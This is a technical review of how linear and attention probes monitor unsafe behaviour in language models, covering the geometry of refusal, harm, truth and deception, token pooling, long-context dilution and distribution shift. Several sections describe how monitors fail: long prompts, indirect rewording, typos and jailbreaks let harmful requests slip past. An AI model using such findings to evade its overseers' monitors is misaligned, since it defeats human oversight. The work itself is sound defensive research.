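One simulation had a graded response, ten inputs, two needed directions and 200 cases. The test correctly rejected k = 1 in 96% of runs, compared with 52% for an eigenvalue test. A second eigenvalue test rejected every k from 0 to 5 in every run, including the correct value, k = 2.

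Passing the test doesn't show that k directions can replace the full activation. If the candidate list lacks a needed direction, neither predictor can use it, so their losses can be equal even though the monitor misses unsafe cases. The test can also miss a direction that matters only in rare cases. Its statistic grows with √n times the difference in average loss, so detecting a direction that reduces the average loss by a tenth as much takes about 100 times as many examples.

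## How many directions does unsafe behavior occupy in language models?

Researchers' counts of the directions behind refusal, harmfulness, truthfulness and deception range from one to a few dozen. Most of these studies counted directions that change the model's behavior, or compared the weights of separate probes. Either count can differ from the structural dimension, which is the smallest number of directions that preserves all the information an activation contains about the label.

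### Refusal

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) gives the simplest answer, which is one direction. It describes a single difference-in-means vector per model as "both necessary and sufficient for refusal", based on experiments in which moving activations along the vector changed whether the model refused. This result does not imply that the vector preserves all the information that predicts refusal.

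In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradients, instead of averaging activations, to search for directions that control refusal. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested. A cone here is the set of all weighted sums of a few orthogonal directions, with nonnegative weights. Directions in these cones generally influenced refusal, though less reliably as the number of dimensions grew. Larger models seemed to support cones with more dimensions, and the researchers could not rule out that they had missed other regions.

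A five-dimensional cone is compatible with a structural dimension of one. Suppose that refusal increases with w·x and depends on nothing else, where x is the activation and w is a vector of length 1. Adding a vector v to the activation changes w·x by w·v, so every v with a positive w·v pushes the model toward refusal. We can choose five orthogonal directions of length 1 whose dot products with w are all 1/√5 ≈ 0.45. Every direction in their cone then increases refusal, although a monitor would need only w to predict refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues also found directions for which moving the activations along one barely changes how strongly they express the others. This is better evidence for several mechanisms, but the effects of separate mechanisms can still add up to a single number that determines refusal.

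Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared refusal directions across 11 categories, including hate speech, requests with missing information and requests beyond the model's abilities. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for orthogonal ones and −1 for opposite ones. In Google's Gemma 2 9B, the cosines were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to orthogonal. Yet in all three models they tested, steering toward refusal along any of the 11 directions had a broadly similar effect on how often the model refused. The refusals differed mainly in wording, with some directions producing moral judgments, for example, and others terse expressions of confusion.

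We can reproduce this pattern with a single needed direction. Let u and t be independent standard normal numbers in the activation. The model refuses whenever u is positive, citing safety if t is positive and missing information if t is negative. Compared with the requests that the model answers, both kinds of refused request average 1.6 higher on u, while t averages 0.8 higher for one kind and 0.8 lower for the other. The two refusal directions therefore have a cosine of

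(1.6² − 0.8²) / (1.6² + 0.8²) = 0.6

If t had twice the standard deviation, the two directions would be orthogonal. In both cases u alone determines whether the model refuses, and steering along either direction raises u. A monitor would need t as well only if it had to report why the model refused.

Joad and colleagues found a broadly similar internal structure. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that express an activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. A small core of features recurred across the categories, while others were specific to one or a few of them. However, they estimated each direction from only 32 prompts per class, so some of the differences between directions may be noise.

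### Harmful requests and harmful actions

Refusal is also distinct from harmfulness. *Minionese* (2026) summarizes work by Zhao and colleagues (2025), who found a harmfulness direction at the user's instruction and a separate refusal direction at the tokens that follow it. Under some jailbreaks, the model still represented the request as harmful but did not refuse. A developer needs these exceptions to tell the two features apart.

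The strongest evidence that harmfulness itself occupies few directions comes from Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*. They trained a probe for each of 55 kinds of harm, such as employment scams and racial hate, on Llama-3.1-8B. In all but one layer, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the total squared length of the 55 weight vectors. But each probe was trained on only ten harmful prompts and, as safe examples, ten ordinary instructions from another dataset, so the shared direction may partly reflect other differences between the two datasets.

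Shah and colleagues deleted each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe, which was also accurate. This doesn't show that a monitor needs a second direction. In the earlier example with two correlated entries, a monitor needed only one direction, yet a new probe still worked to some extent after that direction was deleted. To show that a second direction is needed, a researcher has to keep the first and check whether adding the second improves the best possible prediction.

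The case for several directions is stronger for AI agents. *Agent Safety from Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) studied trajectories, the records of an agent's messages and tool calls. It distinguished harmful content, which is visible in a request or action, from unsafe tool use, which depends on how an action fits its context. For unsafe tool use, it used 180 pairs of trajectories that differed only in the description of the tool the agent called. In one pair, the description in the unsafe version no longer showed which of two inputs was the username and which was the password. For harmful content, it used 258 pairs that shared a scenario but differed in what the agent did.

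In both general-purpose models tested, the difference-in-means directions for the two risks had a cosine near zero through most layers. Noise alone does not explain this, because directions for the same risk, estimated from two separate halves of the pairs, reached a cosine of 0.81 in Qwen and 0.87 in Llama.

The pairs came from two benchmarks, so the researchers repeated the comparison within a single benchmark. They first removed the direction that separated all unsafe trajectories from benign ones, then fitted a readout for each risk. These readouts had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.78 on their own risk and 0.30 to 0.37 on the other. The low AUROCs on the other risk may result from the removal itself. If the removed direction was a difference in means, what remains of the two risks' mean shifts must point in opposite directions, so a readout for one would tend to rank the other backwards. The AUROCs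 of 0.75 to 0.78 are more informative, because if both risks shifted the means along the same line, the removal would have left no shift in the means.

Jiao and Anderson also examined a linear probe they trained on six agent-safety benchmarks. The probe takes 2,560 numbers from Qwen3-4B as input, and their contributions add up to the difference in score between an unsafe trajectory and its safe partner. Half of the average difference came from 23 of the numbers for unsafe tool use and from 16 for harmful content. The 23 supplied only 10.9% of the difference for harmful content, and the 16 supplied only 0.7% for unsafe tool use.

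These counts are not structural dimensions either. The probe adds all its inputs into one score, so it keeps one direction however many entries it uses. Rotating the activation space would change the counts but not the structural dimension. Positive and negative contributions also cancel, so 23 entries can add up to half of the net difference even if hundreds of others have sizable effects.

What matters for a monitor is how the two risks combine. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are independent with variance 1 and average 0 in safe cases. Unsafe tool use raises the average of x₁ by 3, harmful content raises the average of x₂ by 3, and each accounts for half of the unsafe cases. The log-odds are then

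log(e^(3x₁) + e^(3x₂)) + constant

which no single direction can reproduce. The best linear score, x₁ + x₂, has an AUROC of 0.93, while the larger of x₁ and x₂ has one of 0.97. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the linear score catches 42% of unsafe cases and the larger of the two numbers catches 67%. If real risks combine in this way, a single linear probe for both would miss many cases that a two-direction monitor could catch.

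Jiao and Anderson's benchmark results are weak evidence that unsafe behavior occupies more than one direction. Averaging several probes raised the mean F1 score on Qwen3-4B from 80.7% to 85.4%. But averaging can also raise scores just by reducing noise, so the improvement doesn't show that more directions are needed.

### Truth and negation

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) describes a direction that fails on a new kind of statement. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a direction fitted to affirmative statements ranked true ones above false ones with an AUROC of 0.981. On negated statements, its AUROC was 0.079, so it nearly always ranked false statements above true ones.

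The direction from false to true affirmative statements has a cosine of −0.415 with the corresponding direction for negated statements. If both directions have length 1, true affirmative statements average 1 higher than false ones along the affirmative direction, but true negated statements average 0.415 lower than false ones. Along the direction halfway between the two, true statements average 0.54 higher than false ones for both types. Vicidomini's version of this direction had an AUROC of 0.954 on negated statements.

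Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), whose work Vicidomini extends, described a two-dimensional truth subspace. One of its directions tracks truth in both affirmative and negated statements, so the failure on negation does not show that one direction is too few. The other direction reverses its meaning under negation. A monitor could use it only with information about whether the statement was negated, much as x₁ was useless without x₂ in the example where their product determined the label.

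Vicidomini also compared a linear probe trained on the full activation with a single "truth axis", the main direction of the differences between true and false versions of a sentence. The table lists their AUROCs.

| Statements | Truth axis | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| 45 pairs of common facts | 0.938 | 0.989 |
| 250 pairs, many of them obscure | 0.792 | 0.854 |
| 250 pairs from two mixed datasets | 0.638 | 0.841 |

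The linear probe also reads only one direction, so the widening gap between it and the axis shows that the axis was a poor choice of direction, as a difference in means can be. Vicidomini instead interprets the gap as a sign that truth takes more dimensions when the model has learned less or the statements are more varied, but the gap doesn't show that one direction was too few. The lower scores on obscure facts may simply mean that the model had not learned them, since it could complete only 32% of a sample correctly.

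Training on more varied data can often find a better direction. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B for five types of truth, from definitions to ethics. Each probe transferred well to the other types, but the probes reached only about 0.55 on two kinds of lying. One was sycophantic lying, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user. In the other, the prompt tells the model to be dishonest, and a true statement counts as the lie because it violates the user's expectation. Yet a probe trained on all the data did about as well on each dataset as the best individual probe. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found that truth directions also vary with the type of task and the instructions in the prompt, so even a varied training set may leave gaps.

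Ying and colleagues' results also show why cosines between probes can mislead. They could predict a probe's AUROC on another dataset almost perfectly (R² = 0.98) from the correlation between its scores and those of a probe trained on that dataset, but much less accurately (R² = 0.56) from the ordinary cosine between the two probes' weights. For example, the weights (1, 10) and (1, −10) point in almost opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.98. But if the two activation entries they multiply are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 1 and 0.01, the probes' scores have a correlation of +0.98, so the probes are nearly interchangeable.

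### Deception

Deception seems even more varied. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemma 2 9B by pairing factual statements with honest and dishonest system prompts. They varied the prompts to cover different kinds of deception, such as bluffing and concealment, and tested the probes on ten datasets of the model's own responses. Probes trained with the standard prompts had a mean AUROC of 0.689, and those trained with the best single alternative had 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each dataset raised the mean to 0.797, but this somewhat overstates performance because they used the test results to choose.

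Probes trained on the test datasets reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) describes a similar case in Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers by language models. On the benchmark's hazardous-knowledge dataset, only a probe trained on the benchmark detected the lies.

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that organizations should match probes to specific threats instead of looking for a universal detector. That is sensible if a developer knows which kind of deception to expect. But finding a good direction for each of ten datasets doesn't imply a structural dimension of ten. One direction might work for all of them, as it did for the datasets of Ying and colleagues, or a monitor might need several. Training a probe on all ten datasets together would test this better than measuring transfer between narrow probes.

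### Predicting a behavior and causing it

A direction can predict a label without affecting the model's output. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) found that probes could tell almost perfectly whether negated statements were true in every model tested, even though several base models did not use this information in their answers. Conversely, *From Directions to Cones* (2025) identified several directions that steer a model's judgments of truth but have low cosine similarity with the difference in means. As with refusal, these directions could all affect the same scalar.

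*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) measured the overlap between prediction and causal influence for 50 concepts in four language models. Shafran and Geva first calculated how strongly small movements in each direction would change the model's output. This sensitivity was concentrated in about 23 to 47 directions (roughly 1% of the activation's width), depending on the model. Both the sensitive directions and the direction that best promoted a given concept varied with the text. A count of steering directions therefore depends on which texts the researcher uses.

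They then restricted linear probes to the 128 directions with the most influence on the output. Steering with the probes' directions improved by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, while median detection accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%. So ordinary probes use some directions that help prediction but have little causal effect on the output. Most of the concepts were everyday ones, such as geographic locations, so the loss of accuracy could be larger or smaller for unsafe behavior.

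Ying and colleagues found a similar split for truth. Steering a smaller Llama model along their general truth direction slightly weakened its preference for correct answers, while steering along most of the domain-specific directions slightly strengthened it. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) also reports differences between detecting deception and controlling it.

### Measuring the structural dimension

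For a given label, layer and distribution of inputs, the structural dimension is the smallest k at which the best predictor from k directions has as low an average log loss as the best predictor from the full activation. A direct estimate therefore has to compare predictions from k directions with predictions from the full activation.

To estimate the number of directions, a researcher could train networks with first layers of width 1, 2, 4 and so on, along with one that reads the full activation, and use a dimension test to compare their losses on new cases. All the networks need flexible later layers. The data should mix different kinds of unsafe behavior in realistic proportions, since a separate probe for each kind can't show how many directions the kinds need together. With limited data, a tie between a narrower network and a wider one would show only that the researcher can't yet detect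 any benefit from more directions.

Fel and colleagues compared probes for harmful answers and found that adding a hidden layer gave only a small gain, which suggests that a single direction captures most of what a nonlinear probe can find. But a small gain in AUROC can still matter. In the example with unsafe tool use and harmful content, using both directions raised AUROC by only 0.04 but caught far more of the unsafe cases at a low false-positive rate.

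## What is lost by reading one layer or by pooling over tokens?

The structural dimension counts directions within a single activation, but most monitors discard nearly all of a model's activations before they apply a projection. If each activation has 5,120 entries, a 1,000-token conversation gives 5,120,000 numbers at one layer, and averaging over tokens leaves 5,120. The definition of sufficiency still applies if X stands for the whole collection of activations.

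### Information and readability across layers

Let H₁ be the activations of all tokens at one layer and H₂ those at the next. The model computes H₂ from H₁ by a fixed rule, so H₂ can't contain any information about the label that H₁ lacked:

I(Y;H₂) ≤ I(Y;H₁)

If layers were judged by mutual information, the first would always be the best one to monitor, because later processing cannot add information (the data processing inequality). *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) points out that an encrypted message contains as much information as the original but is useful only to a reader who can decrypt it. The paper therefore defines usable information relative to a family of predictors, as the amount by which seeing the input lowers the best average log loss that the family can achieve. This equals mutual information when the family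 includes every possible predictor, but when the family includes only linear probes, a later layer can have more usable information than an earlier one.

The inequality holds for all the tokens together, but it may not hold for a monitor that reads only one token, because attention can add information from earlier tokens to that token's activation.

Both effects appear in the earlier file example, where the model disobeys when x₁ (what the user asked for) and x₂ (what the model is about to do) have the same sign. Suppose each is now +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally likely. An early token holds x₁ and the last token holds x₂. One layer copies x₁ to the last token, and the next multiplies the two numbers using ReLU units. The table shows the information about disobedience, in bits.

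| Stage | All tokens, any predictor | Last token, any predictor | Last token, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before either layer | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After copying x₁ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After multiplying | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A later layer could overwrite the product, and the values in the last column would then fall again. Fel and colleagues erased the background in an image model, but linear probes recovered it within two layers.

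In principle, the last token's final activation may lose no information about the prompt. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, for almost all settings of a model's parameters, different prompts give different final activations at the last token. They found no collisions in billions of tests on six models. Any label that depends only on the prompt is therefore a function of that one activation, but the function could be extremely hard to learn. Their algorithm for recovering a prompt uses the activations of every token, and they leave efficient recovery from the last one to future work. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, and rounding can make two activations identical, but this limits a monitor less than the difficulty of reading the label from the activation.

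### One layer or several

Each layer adds an update to the list of numbers it receives, so a probe that reads two consecutive layers can recover the update by subtracting the earlier list from the later one. Suppose an entry at layer 20 is pure noise with a standard deviation of 10, and layer 21 adds 1 to it in unsafe cases and subtracts 1 in safe ones. That entry has an AUROC of 0.5 at layer 20 and 0.56 at layer 21, but the difference between the two has an AUROC of 1. The probe still computes a single weighted sum, now over the numbers from both layers.

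Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that probes worked clearly better when they read every layer. They trained linear probes on Claude Sonnet 4 and tested them on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They set each threshold to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the all-layer probe, and probes that read fewer layers all did worse. Reading every layer adds little computation. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, they estimated that an all-layer probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

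The benefit of reading more layers and tokens seems to vary between models. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026) trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts labeled for false statements and used them to detect agents pursuing a hidden side task. On Kimi K3, averaging separate linear probes from several layers, each reading one token, gave an AUROC of 0.89. Adding a hidden layer to each probe raised this to 0.94, and two designs that combined many tokens and layers reached 0.98. On the other larger models, all four designs were within 0.05 of each other. The combined designs also compute more flexible functions, so even the Kimi K3 result doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from reading more activations.

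A single token may have done so well because the test appended a question asking whether the model had done anything the user hadn't requested, filled in an answer, and read the activations there. The model's attention could then bring the relevant evidence forward to that token.

The best layer for a single-layer probe depends on the probe's design. Alfano and colleagues tried each of six probe designs on three layers of Beam. In validation, layer 26 was best for their recurrent probe and layer 30 for a probe without memory. We would expect this if usable information depends on the family of predictors.

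### Averages and maximums over tokens

Suppose a probe gives each of 1,000 tokens a score, and in safe conversations these scores are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An unsafe conversation is the same except that one token scores 5 higher. This raises the average score by 5/1,000 = 0.005, which is only 0.16 of the average's standard error (1/√1,000 = 0.032). The maximum score detects the unsafe conversation much more reliably. It exceeds 4.26 in only 1% of safe conversations, while the unsafe token alone exceeds 4.26 77% of the time.

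The maximum does badly when the evidence is weak but spread over many tokens. The next table gives the share of unsafe conversations that each method would catch at a false-positive rate of 1%, assuming normally distributed scores.

| Pooled score | One token, +5 | Ten adjacent tokens, +2 each | All tokens, +0.1 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 2% | 5% | 80% |
| Maximum | 77% | 12% | 2% |
| Highest average over any 10 tokens in a row | 3% | 99% | 4% |

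Real token scores are correlated because neighboring tokens share a context. If every pair of scores had a correlation of 0.1, the standard error of the average would be 0.32, ten times as large as with independent scores, and the single strong token would shift the average by only 0.016 standard errors. But attention can also spread evidence from a harmful token to later ones, which makes it easier for averaging to detect. This may be why averaging performed nearly as well as the best design in the high-stakes tests of McKenzie and colleagues.

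An attention probe can learn which tokens to weight most heavily, but it has trouble with prompts longer than those it was trained on, because each token's share of the total weight shrinks. If the probe gives one harmful token e⁵ ≈ 148 times the weight of each ordinary token, the harmful token gets 60% of the total weight in a 100-token prompt, 13% in a 1,000-token prompt and 0.015% in a million-token prompt. Training on short prompts does little to push this ratio higher.

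Learned token weights can also work worse than equal ones. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that attention pooling did consistently worse than averaging when the classes were unbalanced, and that the gap was widest on long completions. The paper suggests that when evidence is rare, training does little to make the probe attend to the right tokens. Balancing the classes narrowed the gap but did not close it. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), which looked for environmental, social and governance themes in text, the last token worked best for the environmental theme, and the maximum over tokens worked best for the social and governance themes.

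Averages also discard how features vary together. Suppose two features are each +1 or −1 at every token and average zero over a conversation, and they always have the same sign in harmful conversations and opposite signs in safe ones. The average activation is the same in both cases, but the average product of the two features is +1 in harmful conversations and −1 in safe ones. Covariance pooling, which *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compares with averaging and attention, keeps these products.

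### From short prompts to very long ones

Kramár and colleagues tested how probes trained on short prompts perform on long ones. They trained the probes on activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, using 3,175 prompts. They used no long prompts for training or for choosing the alarm thresholds. For testing, they placed harmful cybersecurity requests before, after or among the contents of code repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

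| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Maximum for each attention head | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Attention within 10-token windows, then maximum | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

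The first two probes did reasonably well on short prompts but missed most long attacks, as expected from the dilution examples. Taking the maximum over tokens instead can cause many false positives on long inputs. In the example with independent scores, the threshold of 4.26 gives a 1% false-positive rate for 1,000 tokens, but almost every safe conversation of a million tokens would exceed it. One of the paper's maximum-based probes, with 20 heads, missed no long attacks but flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts.

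Combining attention over short windows with a maximum avoided both problems, and Kramár and colleagues used this design in their further experiments. Training the attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but took 22 times the resources of short-prompt training. They also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs, to try about 2,500 designs. The search independently produced maximum-style pooling, and its final design missed 4.8% of long attacks. Because the search used feedback from some long prompts, it is a weaker test of generalization.

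The best designs were too close to rank reliably. Plain attention was among the strongest on public datasets without a shift in length. The windowed probe's advantage therefore probably comes from handling long conversations better, and a developer whose conversations are all short may not need it.

### Carrying state between tokens

A monitor that runs while the model is still writing has to score the text before the conversation ends, and training it on labels for whole conversations causes a problem. If two conversations begin identically and only one turns harmful, ordinary log loss pushes the probe toward a 50% score throughout the shared harmless beginning. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues average the score over 16 tokens and weight the loss toward the tokens with the highest scores, so the probe can give the beginning a low score without adding much to the loss. Both changes lowered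 the attack success rate, and using them together worked best.

Alfano and colleagues instead had a language model divide long agent sessions into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation, and label each chunk separately. This gave them about a million labeled chunks for training. Their 6,282 test sessions had a median length of 19,200 tokens, and the longest had 221,100.

Their recurrent probe carries 128 numbers from each token to the next, starting from zero in every session. They compared it with a probe that scores each token from its current activation alone, and with an attention probe that keeps a running weighted average of everything so far. The table's ranking score covers false-positive rates up to 10%, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

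| Probe | Chunk ranking score | Harmful chunks caught | Harmless chunks flagged | Harmful sessions caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.835 | 83.3% | 8.7% | 92.7% |
| Attention | 0.786 | 88.4% | 16.7% | 93.0% |
| Recurrent | 0.884 | 93.1% | 10.8% | 94.1% |

Carrying state mainly helped the monitor find which chunks were harmful. It made little difference to whether the monitor flagged a harmful session, since one alarm anywhere in the session is enough. In one session chosen to illustrate the difference, the recurrent probe caught all eight harmful chunks, while the probe without memory missed four later ones in which the model was helping. The attention probe had the lowest chunk ranking score, perhaps because an average over everything so far changes slowly when a session turns from harmless to harmful or back.

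The probe without memory still receives some context, because attention inside Beam has already mixed earlier tokens into each activation. The recurrent probe's advantage therefore suggests that a single activation doesn't hold all the useful history in a form a small network can use. The recurrent probe needs enough data to learn to use the rest. The two probes did about equally well with 10,000 labeled chunks, and the recurrent probe gained more from additional chunks.

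Labels that cover a whole session also lose information about where in the session a harmful request occurs. In a matched comparison, recurrent probes trained on chunk labels had a ranking score of 0.900 for harmful requests, against 0.641 for those trained on one label per session. Session labels were slightly better for ranking whole sessions (0.958 against 0.947).

All the methods did worse on chunks that followed more text. Only 29 of the sessions in this analysis reached 128,000 tokens, and the longer sessions also differed in content, so the study can't show how much of the decline was due to length.

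### When a discarded direction shows up later

Control theory has an exact condition for when a monitor that misses a direction at one moment can detect it from later readings. Suppose a state x(t) changes by a fixed matrix A at each step and the monitor reads C·x(t):

x(t+1) = A x(t)

Adding a vector v to the starting state changes the reading at step t by CAᵗv. The change therefore stays hidden forever only if

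Cv = CAv = CA²v = … = 0

For a state with d entries, it is enough to check that CAᵏv = 0 for k from 0 to d − 1, because higher powers of A are linear combinations of the lower ones. If only v = 0 satisfies all d conditions, the system is called observable.

For example, suppose the state has two entries, the monitor reads only x₁, and at each step

x₁(t+1) = 0.9x₁(t) + 0.5x₂(t)

x₂(t+1) = 0.9x₂(t)

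If the state starts at (2, 4), the first reading is 2 and the second is 0.9 × 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.8. A monitor that stores the first reading can calculate x₂ = (3.8 − 0.9 × 2)/0.5 = 4. If the coefficient 0.5 were zero, x₂ would never affect any reading. If the coefficient were 0.01, the system would still be observable in theory, but noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each reading would give the estimate of x₂ an error of about 13, too large for the monitor to distinguish 4 from 0.

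A language model is not a linear system of this kind. New tokens keep arriving, and attention draws on the whole history, not just the previous state. *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (Liu, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) notes that the standard extension to nonlinear systems needs smoothness assumptions that language models don't meet. The paper studies what can be inferred about a model's internal states from its output text, and proves that when the system prompt is hidden, several internal histories can produce the same text.

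The linear condition, with depth in place of time, is still a useful approximation over a few layers, because each layer acts roughly like a matrix on small changes to an activation. If a probe misses a small change at layer 20, a probe that also reads layers 21 and 22 can detect it unless the later readings miss its effects too.

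## Does a monitor stay sufficient when inputs or the model change?

The results so far concern one model and one distribution of inputs, but a deployed monitor usually stays in use after both have changed. Users send new kinds of requests, and developers fine-tune or replace the model, sometimes without retraining the monitor.

### Three kinds of change

A projection BᵀX is sufficient when the probability of unsafe behavior satisfies p(x) = g(Bᵀx), for some function g, at every activation x that can occur. This condition doesn't depend on how common each activation is, so the projection stays sufficient if deployment changes how often familiar activations occur but leaves p(x) the same at each one. If the overall share of unsafe cases changes while safe and unsafe cases each keep their own distribution of activations, the log-odds change by the same constant everywhere. The projection is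 then still sufficient, and the ranking of cases stays the same, although p(x) itself changes.

The guarantee does not extend to activations outside the old support, because the equation does not cover them. In the earlier example with harmfulness and refusal, a monitor that measured only refusal was sufficient until jailbreaks produced a combination of the two that was not in the training data.

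A monitor is also not guaranteed to stay sufficient if the link between activation and behavior changes, which can happen when a developer updates the model or redefines the label. The new function p(x) can depend on any direction, including those the monitor discards.

Even a sufficient monitor can make more errors when the mix of inputs changes. Suppose the scores of safe conversations follow a normal distribution, and the threshold flags 1% of them. If new traffic raises the average safe score by half a standard deviation, the same threshold flags 3.4% of them.

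A monitor may get worse after deployment because its threshold no longer suits the scores, and a new threshold fixes this. The model may instead have changed so that the information lies along other directions, in which case a refitted probe works again. Or the monitor may have discarded a direction that now matters, and no new threshold can recover the information lost with it.

### New proportions can expose an old loss

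In the two-route example, behavior is unsafe when x₁ or x₂ exceeds 1.5, and a monitor that reads only x₁ catches 52% of unsafe cases. Suppose that 10% of unsafe cases now come from activations with x₁ above 1.5, and 90% from activations with x₂ above 1.5. The monitor catches all of the 10%. It also catches the 6.7% of the remaining cases in which x₁ happens to be above 1.5 too:

0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.067 = 0.16

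Recall falls to 16% and AUROC falls from 0.76 to 0.58, although neither the model nor the monitor has changed. A monitor that uses both numbers still catches every case. The x₁ monitor was never sufficient, and the new proportions only increased the share of cases it misses because of the direction it discarded.

A direction can look unhelpful in training because the developer judges it with too simple a predictor. *Extreme Dimension Reduction for Handling Covariate Shift* (2017) simulates a response that traces a V as one input increases. Over the whole training range, that input is not very predictive. In deployment, all of its values lie under one arm of the V, and it becomes the best predictor. A sufficient projection would have kept this input, but a developer who ranked directions by how much they helped a linear model might have dropped it.

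### Requests that the model answers

Something similar to the two-route example seems to happen with real monitors. Catching a harmful request matters little if the model would have refused it anyway. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) therefore measured recall separately on the harmful requests that a model answers.

Karne took 647 harmful requests from three benchmarks and prepared an indirect, a direct and a blunt version of each. Language-model judges and two human annotators checked that the intent stayed the same. Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT received each version eight times, and a version counted as answered if the model complied at least once. Gemma answered 340 of the indirect versions, 71 of the direct ones and 12 of the blunt ones. For 344 requests, it refused the blunt version every time but answered a softer one. Two automated graders agreed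 that Gemma had given a harmful answer to 297 of these 344.

Karne tested four language models that classify text, two probes on Gemma's activations, and Latent Guard, which compares an activation with the averages for known harmful and harmless prompts. At its threshold, each monitor flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts. The middle columns of the table cover the indirect versions.

| Monitor | Refused requests caught | Answered requests caught | Missed, of the 344 |
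|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (text) | 26% | 4% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard (text) | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| WildGuard (text) | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (text) | 63% | 55% | 153 |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 270 |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% | 261 |

The two probes still had AUROCs of 0.91 and 0.92 on the indirect versions. But a monitor can have a high AUROC without catching any harmful requests that the model wouldn't refuse anyway. Suppose harm scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, with a mean of 0 for harmless requests and 2.6 for harmful ones. If the model refuses and the monitor flags every request scoring above 2.33, the monitor has an AUROC of 0.97 and catches 61% of harmful requests, but the model would have refused all of them without it.

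Gemma's activations show a milder version of this. Karne's harm reading is an activation's position along a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests, measured in standard deviations of the harmless ones. For the 344 requests, the reading in Gemma fell by 3.8 standard deviations from the blunt version to the one that Gemma answered. A similar reading in Qwen3Guard fell by 2.1, but we can't compare the two drops because each model has its own units. Answered requests averaged 1.2 to 1.5 in Gemma, below Latent Guard's cutoff, which was equivalent to 2.1.

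Qwen3Guard also seems to respond to bluntness itself. Karne added the average difference between activations on blunt and indirect requests to the guard's activations, without changing the text. The guard then flagged 100% of answered indirect requests, up from 26%. When Karne measured the difference only on harmless requests, the guard flagged 96%.

Combining monitors helped little because they tended to miss the same requests. Of the 21 possible pairs, 15 missed requests together more often than they would have if their errors were independent. When an alarm from either monitor counted, the best pair missed 108 of the 344 requests instead of 153. But its false-positive rate was 1.8%, and at that rate gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 116. When the combined false-positive rate was held at 1%, no such pair beat gpt-oss-safeguard alone, and all seven monitors together missed 184.

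Even with a cutoff that flagged 10% of harmless prompts, Gemma's harm reading missed half of the answered indirect requests, against 14% of the refused ones, so a moved threshold doesn't explain these results. The model also stayed the same throughout. A lost direction best explains the probes' results, since they probably learned to follow blunt wording, which usually accompanies harm in their training data. However, Karne did not retrain a probe on indirect requests, so it isn't certain that Gemma's activations hold the missing evidence in a readable form. The text does contain that evidence, because Qwen3Guard learned to use it. After fine-tuning on harmful and harmless requests at all three levels of bluntness, it caught 89% of answered indirect requests that it had not seen, up from 24%, and flagged only 1.1% of harmless indirect ones.

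### Typos and unfamiliar inputs

Changes to the input that don't affect its meaning can also make a probe less accurate. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained a linear probe to detect malicious prompts from the last token of the user's message in Llama-3.1-8B. They then added about three ordinary typos per message, such as a neighboring key or a wrong punctuation mark. AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, but recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, even after the threshold was reset.

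A typo rotated the activation at its own token by 43° to 56°, and the effect fell below 15% of that within about ten tokens. The probe was therefore reading an unfamiliar activation before the typo's effect had faded. When the researchers appended a short fixed text to the message and read the probe there, the loss shrank to 0.6 percentage points. Training the original probe on messages with typos still left a loss of 3.7 points. Since the information was available a few tokens later, the loss is best explained by reading the probe at only one position.

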